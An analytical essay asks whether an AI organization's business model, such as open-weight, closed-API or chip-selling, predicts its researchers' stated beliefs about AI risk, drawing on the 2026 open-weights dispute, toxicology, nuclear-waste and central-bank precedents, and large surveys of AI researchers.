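# Does an organization's business model predict what its researchers believe about AI risk?

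## The question and the kinds of employer

AI researchers disagree about how much harm the technology could do. Some think it could lead to human extinction, while others think that fear distracts from present problems such as fraud and lost jobs. Most of these researchers work for organizations with a stake in the answer, because governments base AI rules partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. Commentators therefore often explain a researcher's view of the risk by pointing to the researcher's employer.

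A dispute from July 2026 is typical. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, had released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and published its weights. Weights (or parameters) are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. Amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using such Chinese models, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied companies behind a letter defending open weights. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to them, did not sign. Critics accused it of trying to shield its business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied this in *Our position on open-weights models*.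 He wrote that his concern, which he had held for years, was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models.

Anthropic's position fits its business, which makes the accusation plausible. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that both still depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, they signed days late, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Even so, three companies that earn money from AI in much the same way took different sides on a public question.

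Individual researchers may also disagree with their company's leaders. On July 28, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented wide access to powerful AI as a safeguard, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The same day, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signers.

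### Three claims inside one accusation

The statement that Anthropic's employees fear AI because fear is good for the company contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that companies take public positions that suit them. Letters, lobbying records and executives' essays bear on this claim, which could be true even if none of the companies' researchers agreed with those positions. Another claim is that a company's researchers share its position. Only data about individuals can settle that, and Zhao's signature is a small example of why a chief executive's essay is a poor substitute for asking the staff.

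The last claim is that an organization's business model, meaning how it pays for its AI work and what it does with the models it builds, causes its researchers' beliefs. This claim is the hardest to establish, partly because beliefs can also shape the business model. A founder who already fears misuse has a reason to keep weights private. If Amodei's account of his long-held views is right, Anthropic's business model may be a result of its founders' beliefs. But his account also suits him, so it cannot settle the matter.

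### What there is to measure

A *risk belief* is what a person thinks about how likely and how severe harm from AI is, up to human extinction. Researchers can't observe it directly, but they can collect *stated beliefs*, which are survey or interview answers, signatures, and posts. The two may differ because people guard their jobs and reputations, or because the statement was about something else. For example, the signers of the pacing letter asked for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). A person might want such tools as a precaution while thinking disaster unlikely.

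The *employer gap* is the difference in average stated belief between the staff of two kinds of employer. Suppose staff at firm A put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent on average, and staff at firm B put it at 10 percent. The gap is ten percentage points. It might have arisen through *selection*, where people's beliefs affect which employers they join, get hired by or leave, or through *influence*, where working somewhere changes what a person believes.

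A single survey cannot tell these apart. In one possible history, the two groups already differed by ten points on the day they were hired and nobody has changed their mind since. In another, both groups started at 15 percent and then moved five points in opposite directions. Today's answers would be identical. Each person's present answer equals the answer they would have given at hiring plus the change since then, so for current staff:

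*gap today = difference in average belief at hiring + difference in average change since hiring*

Selection affects the first term. It includes departures as well as arrivals. If the most worried people resign from firm B, the average level of worry among those who remain falls without anyone changing their mind. Influence affects the second term, but so does the news, which staff at the two firms may react to differently.

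A *confounder* is a third factor that affects both where people work and what they believe. Country is an obvious candidate. If Chinese and American researchers held different beliefs about AI risk, and Chinese firms published model weights more often, then staff at open-weight and closed firms would hold different beliefs even if release policy didn't affect what anyone believed.

### Why the usual list of employers fails

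Discussions of this topic tend to sort employers into open-weight developers, closed API developers, universities and startups. A closed API developer keeps its model's weights private and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model on the developer's machines.

These labels can overlap because they describe different things. "Open-weight" describes what an organization does with its models, and "startup" describes its age and size. Moonshot AI is both. ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) calls the company a startup and its Kimi K3 an open-weight model. Counting Moonshot only as a startup would mix any effect of publishing weights into the startup average, and the same problem arises with the open-weight average if Moonshot is counted only there.

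Published research has used lists with similar overlaps. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and gave each a single affiliation type: seven at frontier AI companies, four formerly at such companies, nine in academia, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. They defined frontier companies as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That grouping suits a study of automating AI research, but it is unhelpful for a question about business models because it puts Meta, then best known for giving models away, together with Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights.

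"Frontier employee" also means something slightly different in the pacing letter than in the interviews. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) places all of the letter's signers at companies building frontier models, and it includes staff of venture-backed labs such as Thinking Machines among them.

### Three separate codes

A better scheme records three facts about each employer and leaves them separate.

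*Release policy* is whether an organization publishes the weights of the language models it is releasing at the time. "Open" means it publishes the weights of its main models, "closed" means it publishes none, and "mixed" means it publishes some and keeps others private. Older releases don't count, because published weights stay in circulation and a single release would otherwise make a firm open forever. Open weights are less than open source in the strict sense. For example, OpenAI shared the weights of its 2025 models without the underlying code and training data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*.

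*Source of money* is whatever pays for the AI work. Meta's money comes mainly from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land. Zuckerberg has said the company does not rely on selling access to its models (Fortune, 2025). Younger developers rely on investors. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show growing revenue to do it. Two firms with the same release policy can therefore get their money from different sources.

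*Age and size* is the founding year and, roughly, the headcount. In the table below, "large" means more than about a thousand employees.

| Employer | Date of code | Release policy | Main source of money | Founded; size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nov 2019 | Open (GPT-2) | Donors, investors | 2015; small |
| OpenAI | June 2020 | Closed (GPT-3, by API) | Investors, API sales | 2015; small |
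| OpenAI | Aug 2025 | Mixed (gpt-oss open, flagship models closed) | Subscriptions, API sales, investors | 2015; large |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Closed | API sales, subscriptions, investors | 2021; large |
| Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Mixed (Gemma open, Gemini closed) | Google's advertising and cloud business | 2010; large |
| Meta | April 2025 | Open (Llama 4) | Advertising | 2004; large |
| Meta | April 2026 | Closed (Muse Spark) | Advertising | 2004; large |
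| Meta | Oct 2026 | Mixed (Muse Spark Open) | Advertising | 2004; large |
| xAI | Aug 2025 | Mixed (an older Grok model open) | Investors, subscriptions | 2023; large |
| Mistral | Feb 2024 | Mixed | Investors, API sales | 2023; small |
| Amazon | Dec 2024 | Closed (Nova) | Retail and cloud business | 1994; large |
| Nvidia | June 2024 | Open (Nemotron) | Chip sales | 1993; large |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Nothing released | Investors | 2024; small |
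| Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Open (Kimi K3) | Investors, API sales | 2023; small |
| DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | Open (R1) | Its parent, a hedge fund | 2023; small |
| Universities | Any | Varies by project | Public funds, fees, grants, gifts | Varies |

The entries vary in reliability. Those for Meta's 2026 models and for gpt-oss follow the companies' own announcements. Those for xAI, Mistral, Amazon, Nvidia, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek, and OpenAI's for 2020, are based on general knowledge of well-known launches and have not been checked against the companies' documents. Several of these are also old, and the firms have released more models since. Matching a 2026 survey to Amazon or Mistral therefore requires checking the company's current policy first.

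Coding an employer's source of money separately from whether it publishes weights allows comparisons that the old list hid. Nvidia and DeepSeek both publish weights, but Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, while DeepSeek is funded by a hedge fund's profits. If their researchers held similar beliefs about AI risk, the source of money would be unlikely to explain the similarity.

### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

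OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its work. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, holding back the full version for some months because it feared misuse. In June 2020 it released GPT-3 only through an API, which it turned into a paid service. The company then published no language model's weights until August 5, 2025, when *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. It kept the weights of its flagship models private. In the summer of 2026 Axios described its chief executive, Sam Altman, as trying to take both sides by backing investment in open models while selling closed ones.

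Meta later took a similar course, from open to closed and then partly back. It began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives because institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compares that argument with his later caution. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes him writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

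Meta's practice changed on April 8, 2026, when *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced a model available in the company's own apps and, for selected users, through a private API preview. Fortune (2026) judged this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which outsiders could at least pay to use. On August 10 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the company's first open release in more than a year. On October 15 it released another, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer, and a licence with "limited commercial terms". Apache 2.0 has no such terms, so anyone classifying employers carefully would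 also record the licence.

The April 2026 launch is a better date for the start of Meta's retreat than the July 2025 letter, because the letter committed Meta to nothing and outsiders can check a release.

Comparisons between employers need dates like these because policies can change quickly. Field and colleagues contrast Meta's open-source culture with OpenAI's more closed approach, and they held their interviews in August and September 2025. Zuckerberg had published his cautious letter only days before that period began, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in its first week. By the following April, Meta had launched a closed flagship model, and the contrast had nearly reversed. An undated code for Meta would match its 2024 policies with the opinions of people who worked there after those policies had changed. Dating policy changes also helps researchers look for influence, by checking whether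 opinions shift when a firm changes policy but keeps most of its staff.

### University staff with company ties

Many university AI researchers have company ties, so universities are an imperfect comparison group of people who study AI without selling it. Yann LeCun was both a professor at New York University and a leading scientist at Meta for more than a decade. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google until 2023. A form that allows only one answer to "Where do you work?" would classify each of them as entirely academic or entirely corporate.

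Company funding is harder to see than a second job. A company may pay for a doctoral student's fellowship, donate computing time to a laboratory or fund a professor's project, and none of this appears in an email address. Future employment matters too, because a student who hopes to join an AI company next year may already care what that company thinks. Five of the nine academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were doctoral students.

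Misfiling people in this way usually makes the gap between employers look smaller than it is. Suppose independent academics put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent on average and company staff put it at 10 percent. If a fifth of the people filed under "academia" think like company staff, the academic average drops to 14 percent and the gap shrinks from five points to four. An analyst can address this by asking each person for their main employer, any second post and the share of time it takes, and any company funding over the past few years, all as of the day of the survey. The analyst can then calculate the gap with everyone included and again without the academics who have company ties.

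## What each business model predicts

Now that we have sorted employers by release policy, money and size, we can ask which beliefs would be useful to each of them. Critics of the AI industry have already offered answers, mostly about companies that keep their weights private.

### Why a closed developer might stress danger

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he expected licensing rules to "crush innovation", though he favoured "thoughtful regulation". Business Insider's summary says he accused the companies of lying, which concerns their public statements, not their researchers' beliefs.

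David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers the rules that should restrain it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, which doesn't really answer a charge about motive. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, after leaving the post. Vice President JD Vance had suggested more generally that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.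 The same reasoning applies to Sacks, since startup investors gain from lighter rules.

The argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose a government made developers certify each new model, at a cost of $20 million. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on a certificate, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Open-weight developers would also have trouble with any rule that made them monitor a model's users or withdraw the model after an accident, because they can do neither once other people have downloaded the weights.

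Fear of AI might also help to sell it. In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected IPO (its first sale of shares to the public), company insiders warned that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts and investors whether they minded the warnings. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said no. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Peck adds that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves. These are a few market watchers' opinions about how investors react to warnings, so they are weak evidence about why anyone gives one.

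### Why the same company might stay calm

Paul Kedrosky, an investor whom Peck also interviewed, said some of his peers feared that talk of doom would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company. A developer that calls its product hazardous also gives people who later sue it evidence that it knew of the danger, and gives regulators a reason to delay the next launch. Axios notes that the companies lobbying hardest for regulation also have "the most to lose from an AI slowdown". A purely selfish closed developer would therefore want the public worried enough to accept licensing, but not worried enough to demand a halt.

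Less than two months before Ng accused large technology companies of wanting too much regulation, Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who has long warned about AI, made the opposite accusation. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, reports Russell's view that the technology sector had held back regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens".

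### Open-weight developers, chip sellers and universities

Governments that fear misuse may try to stop developers from publishing weights. That would end an open-weight developer's main activity, so the developer has a reason to describe release as safe. A chip seller such as Nvidia earns more when more people train and run models, and would lose sales if governments limited training or exports. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's letter defending open weights fits that interest.

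Even here, the incentives are mixed. Mark Zuckerberg's argument that wide access protects people from concentrated power is more persuasive if the audience fears powerful AI in a few hands. If fear makes companies spend more on AI for defence, some of that money goes on chips.

Academics' views are harder to predict from their incentives. Alarm can attract grants and invitations, but scepticism can win a reputation for independence. University laboratories that cannot afford to train large models also depend on downloading other people's, which gives them a reason to favour open release. Economists who study their own profession have described a related pressure to find striking results, because academics need publications and journals prefer such results. A striking result about AI could be alarming or reassuring, so this pressure does not predict which view academics as a group will favour.

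These arguments all concern what an organization gains when the public holds some belief. A researcher's answers to an anonymous survey hardly affect public opinion, so the employer's interest would have to influence those answers in some other way. Researchers may own shares in the company, their managers may promote people who agree with them, or the company may have hired people who already shared its views. People may also come to believe what they repeat at work, a possibility that psychologists have tested in experiments on self-persuasion. An employer's interest is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, however it influences researchers.

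### Why the accusation needs a direction

Someone who holds that closed developers stress danger to hurt rivals, and play it down to avoid lawsuits, can explain a frightened workforce and a relaxed one equally well. That flexibility makes the theory useless for prediction, and Bayes' rule shows why:

*odds on the theory after a survey = odds before × (chance of the result if the theory is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)*

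Suppose a survey finds that staff at closed developers worry more about AI risk than academics do, and that this result had a 50 percent chance if the theory being tested is false. A theory that allows for either outcome might also give the result a 50 percent chance, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and the survey doesn't change the theory's odds. A theory that predicts more worry among staff might give it an 80 percent chance. Finding that result would then multiply the theory's odds by 1.6, and not finding it would multiply them by 0.4.

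The predictions in the table below are based on Ng and Sacks's version of the argument, in which closed developers benefit from fear of AI. The table covers two survey questions because an employer's interest may affect answers to one more than the other. The catastrophe question asks how likely AI is to cause harm on the scale of human extinction. The release question asks how dangerous it is to publish the weights of the most capable models. "Higher" and "lower" mean above or below the average answer from university researchers who have no company ties.

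| Employer type | Interest behind the prediction | Catastrophe question | Release question | Contradicted if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer selling access (Anthropic) | Rules burden rivals; fear advertises the product | Higher | Much higher | Staff worry no more than academics |
| Mixed developer selling access to closed flagship models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | The same, but rules would also burden its open models | Slightly higher | Higher | Staff worry less than academics, or more than staff at closed developers |
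| Open-weight developer (Moonshot AI, DeepSeek) | Limits on release would stop its main activity | Lower | Much lower | Staff worry as much as academics |
| Chip seller (Nvidia) | Limits on training or exports would cut sales | Lower | Lower | Staff worry as much as academics |
| Advertising company with its own models (Meta) | Interest follows its release policy | Lower until April 2026, then rising | Much lower until April 2026, then rising | Answers stay the same after the change of policy |
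| Startup building on other developers' models | Needs cheap models and light rules | Lower | Lower | Staff worry as much as academics |
| University, with company money or a second job | Shares the company's interest | Closer to that company's staff | Closer to that company's staff | Answers match those of academics without ties |
| University, no company ties | Points both ways | Baseline | Baseline | No prediction |

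People who build a technology may think better of it than outsiders do, whatever their employer sells. That explanation and the business-model theory both predict low worry at open-weight developers, chip sellers and startups, so finding low worry there would support both. The row for closed developers is the most informative because it is the only one where the predictions differ. If builders are generally optimistic, researchers at closed developers should worry less than those in universities, but the business-model theory predicts that they worry more.

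A high average level of worry at Anthropic alone wouldn't show that selling access to closed models makes researchers worry about AI risk, because Anthropic's founders say they were worried before they had a product. Amazon would be a useful comparison if its release policy is still closed. If Amazon's AI researchers worried no more than academics while Anthropic's worried much more, the cause would probably be something about Anthropic other than its business model. Both examples in the open-weight row are Chinese, so a fair test would compare open and closed developers within one country.

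### Toxicologists and the companies that sell chemicals

The table gives the direction of each predicted difference, but designing a survey also requires some idea of how big a gap to look for. Toxicology offers a useful precedent because people with similar training work for chemical companies, universities and regulators. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published the first survey in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account by Neil (Kraus under another name), Malmfors and Slovic, describes a questionnaire about chemical risks completed by 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

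The standard comparison has become a survey question about whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in people. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) breaks down the American answers by employer and reports Canadian toxicologists' answers to the same question. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports answers from Britain. The percentages show how many agreed.

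| Survey | Replies | Industry | Universities | Government | Industry–university gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 1992 | 170 | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% | 26.9 points |
| Canada, 1993 | 150 of 490 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% | 16.2 points |
| Britain, 1994 | 312 of 857 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% | 9.6 points |

The industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in all three countries, but the gap shrank each time. The groups were small, and the margin of error on the gap is roughly 20 points either way in Canada and 13 in Britain, so neither survey alone rules out a gap of zero on this item. The American figure probably overstates the gap a new survey would find, because the researchers singled the item out after seeing a striking difference, and such differences tend to shrink when measured again.

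A second item asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical is a reliable guide to a person's, without mentioning cancer. In Britain, 51.7 percent of industry toxicologists agreed, against 36.9 percent of academics. When the item specified evidence of cancer, agreement fell by 22 points in industry and rose by about two among academics. So industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests more than academics did, but trusted them less when the tests found evidence of cancer. This could have an innocent explanation. Among all the British respondents, 85.5 percent thought that animal studies overstate cancer risk because some effects occur only at high doses, and industry staff, who do more testing, may see more of these false alarms. Agreement also fell by about 15 points among government toxicologists, who had no commercial interest in the chemicals.

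Women made up 38.1 percent of the British academics and 22.9 percent of the industry toxicologists, and women rated most risks higher. This difference probably explains only part of the gap on the cancer item. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to agree with the item, it would account for about three of the 9.6 points. Differences in work experience are harder to adjust for, and Slovic and colleagues leave the causes to further research.

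Each of these surveys recorded people's views only once, after they had taken the job, so none can separate selection from influence. A chemical manufacturer's interest is also much clearer than an AI company's, which weakens the comparison. The manufacturer gains if people think its products are safe, and few people start a chemical company because they fear chemicals, whereas the founders of at least one AI company say fear of AI was part of their reason for starting it.

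### Scientists and nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) analyses a larger survey, of 1,011 scientists and engineers. They were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues) reports response rates of 67 and 75 percent, about twice those of the toxicology surveys. Respondents rated the risk of each stage of handling nuclear waste from 1 (extreme) to 5 (none), and the scientists' averages were all close to 3.

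Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those at federal organizations and private research laboratories or in business consulting. Life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that the type of employer made a difference independently of field. The difference between employers therefore can't be explained entirely by worried people becoming biologists and biologists becoming professors. Worried physicists might still avoid nuclear laboratories, however, and as in toxicology, the survey has no record of what people thought before they were hired.

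The abstract reports statistically significant differences, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but doesn't give their sizes. In a sample this large, even small differences can be significant. If the 1,011 respondents had been split evenly into two groups, a difference of about 0.11 on the five-point scale would have been enough. The study is therefore better evidence that an employer gap exists than that it is large.

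In the toxicology surveys, government staff usually answered more like academics than like industry staff. On nuclear waste, however, federal scientists answered more like those in private laboratories. The federal government produces nuclear waste and runs the sites that handle it, so an employer's stake in the hazard may matter more than whether it makes a profit. If so, a nonprofit that builds powerful AI models would be a poor stand-in for a neutral university. The comparison is loose in one respect, since nuclear waste was a familiar material by 1990, while the AI systems people fear most may not exist yet.

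### Economists who judge their own bank's policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks tried to revive their economies with quantitative easing, buying bonds on a huge scale. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of how well this worked in the United States, Britain and the euro area, grouping them by their authors' employers. On average, the studies found that purchases worth 1 percent of GDP raised output by 0.24 percent at the peak. After adjusting for country, number of authors and their experience, papers written entirely by central bankers found an effect 0.152 percentage points larger than papers written entirely by academics. All of the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with only half of the academic papers.

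That gap depends heavily on a few very large estimates. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, repeated the analysis with methods that give extreme values less weight. One method cut the 0.152 to 0.041 and another to almost exactly zero, and neither result was statistically significant. Weale and Wieladek have an interest of their own, because they wrote one of the studies in the sample while working at the Bank of England. Fabo and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence* (2023), arguing that most of the extreme estimates came from influential papers in respectable journals and deserved full weight. They may be right about the papers' quality, but methods that limit the influence of a few papers are better for predicting how a typical central banker differs from a typical academic, and they suggest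 a small gap.

Weale and Wieladek did confirm that central bank economists who reported larger effects on output later got better promotions. An estimate one standard deviation higher (roughly, the usual distance from the average) went with rising about half a rank further, such as half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. The analysis rests on only 33 pairs of authors and papers, and the link was no longer significant when Fabo and colleagues added people with no recorded job change. The link is still the best evidence of influence in any of these fields, because it identifies a reward. But promotion can also work as selection, if a bank advances people who already believed in its policy.

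Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, provides a better test because its leaders opposed quantitative easing. If economists tend to agree with their bosses, its researchers should have found weaker effects than academics did. They did for output, where their estimates of the peak effect were 0.88 percentage points lower than academics' estimates, while those from other euro-area central banks were 0.44 points higher. However, only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, and a sceptical bank may hire economists who were already sceptical. The design still suits AI well, since open-weight and closed developers are also employers in one industry with opposing interests.

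The main weakness of the comparison with AI is that Fabo and colleagues studied published estimates rather than beliefs. Managers review every paper before release at 38 percent of the 24 central banks that answered their survey. An anonymous survey of AI researchers would avoid that kind of review. It would probably find a smaller gap than a comparison of company papers would, if part of the gap comes from managers rather than researchers' beliefs.

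### The size of gap to look for

The Canadian and British toxicology surveys are the best basis for estimating the size of the gap, because they measured individuals' views of a risk and replicated an earlier finding. They suggest a gap of about 10 to 15 percentage points on an agree-or-disagree question. This is only a rough guide for AI, because the gap could be much larger at a company that attracts people because they fear AI, and there could be no gap at a company whose incentives encourage both higher and lower estimates of the risk.

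To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even the lower figure, a gap of ten points, at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 380 respondents from each of the two types of employer. About 45 from each would be enough to detect a gap as large as the American toxicologists'. If a survey with 380 per group found a gap of less than three points, that would be good evidence against a gap of ten, and the prediction in the tested row of the table would have failed.

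## Large surveys comparing universities with industry

Several research groups have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, enough in principle to detect a ten-point gap between two kinds of employer. None sorted employers by business model. At most they compared universities with firms, so their results can be used to test whether researchers at companies think differently about AI risk from other researchers, but not to test the more specific predictions above.

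### Who gets an invitation and who replies

Surveys of AI researchers usually email people who have recently published AI research, which misses company researchers whose employers don't let them publish. Closed developers keep more of their work secret, so those of their staff who are surveyed may be unusually close to academia. That would make the difference in beliefs between university and industry researchers look smaller than it is.

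If company staff reply to a survey half as often as academics, the comparison is still fair as long as those who reply are typical of their colleagues. It can mislead when people's opinions affect whether they reply. Suppose 30 percent of researchers in both universities and companies fear a catastrophe. Academics reply at the same rate whatever they think, but in companies 16 percent of the worried people reply and only 8 percent of the others. About 46 percent of the company replies will then come from worried people, and the survey will show a 16-point gap that doesn't exist.

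The results also depend on how the question is worded. One of the two largest surveys measured people's greatest worry about AI, and the other measured their estimate of the chance of extinction, which is a different belief.

### The greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a University College London (UCL) survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who wrote AI papers posted on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organizations and 23 percent in industry or the public sector. The responses date from June and July 2024, and UCL first published an account of them in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

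The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use, 9.9 percent for misuse, 8.8 percent for misinformation and 7.1 percent for jobs. The existential risk figure is low partly because the team put two related worries in separate categories. Another 4 percent of answers mentioned aligning or controlling AI, and 1 percent mentioned human disempowerment. Counting all three as fear of losing control would give 8.4 percent, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one of these categories.

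O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' worries to vary with their employers' incentives, and tested for differences between sectors. The table lists the comparisons they describe. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups held the same views.

| Item | Firms | Universities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest worry is hype | 7% | 4% | Different (p = .00002) |
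| Greatest worry is jobs | 9% | 7% | Different, no p-value given |
| Greatest worry is the environment | 0% | 2% | Different (p = .00002) |
| The public worries too much about AI's risks | More agree | Fewer agree | Different |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% | No significant difference |
| Most people don't understand AI's potential risks | Similar | Similar | No significant difference |
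| Computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks | Similar | Similar | No significant difference |
| Concern about AI's impact on different groups in society | Similar | Similar | No significant difference |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If there were no real differences, testing all 51 codes at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce about 2.5 false positives (51 × 0.05). A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about .001. The differences on hype and the environment easily meet this stricter threshold, but the difference on jobs probably doesn't. If about 800 of the answers came from people in firms, the rounded percentages for jobs imply a p-value of roughly .06.

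A modest pattern remains. Researchers in firms are more bothered than university researchers by exaggerated claims about AI, hardly ever name the environment as their greatest worry, and are more likely to think the public worries too much. Only the last difference is about AI risk in general. It fits the idea that people who build AI are generally optimistic, and fits poorly with the idea that companies generally teach their staff to be afraid.

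O'Donovan and colleagues do not report whether concern about existential risk differed between universities and industry. A difference would have been hard to detect, because only about 126 people named existential risk as their greatest worry. With so few, the survey could reliably detect only a difference of about two percentage points or more, such as 5 percent in firms against 3 percent in universities.

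Respondents' greatest worries differed more by whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable than by whether they worked at a firm or a university. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Hype was the greatest worry for 10 percent of those who thought AGI was not inevitable and 2 percent of those who thought it was, a gap of eight points, compared with three points between firms and universities. Existential risk and alignment were the greatest worry for 1 percent of those who thought AGI was not inevitable and 5 percent of those who thought it was.

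Small differences like these are easily mistaken for an effect of working in industry. O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors, and about one in four of all their respondents, most of whom were academics, would let companies train on any public data. Tech Brew (2025) gave about the same figure, 25 percent, for people in the AI industry, but contrasted them with academics, whom it described as closer to the British public's 20 percent.

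### The chance of extinction

The other large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, produced a much more alarming headline. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025.

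Everyone who completed the survey received two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, they were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist someday. They were then asked to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. For the other, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of three wordings.

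| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

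The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet slightly more people gave the narrower outcome a probability of at least 10 percent. The four-point difference could be chance, but careful forecasters should have produced a difference in the opposite direction. People may have rated the specific danger higher because naming it made it easier to imagine.

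Grace and colleagues compared researchers in industry with those in academia. On the first question, the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both groups. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes. Their median was 12.75 percent for "extremely good", compared with 10 percent in academia, and 30 percent for "on balance good", compared with 25 percent in academia. On the extinction questions, the median was also 5 percent in both groups.

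The wording of the question therefore affected answers more than the respondent's employer did. Just over half the respondents gave an answer of 10 percent or more to the question about losing control, so its median is at least 10 percent, while the other wordings have medians below 10. Anyone who compares an industry figure from one survey with an academic figure from another that asked a different question could easily mistake the effect of wording for a difference between employers.

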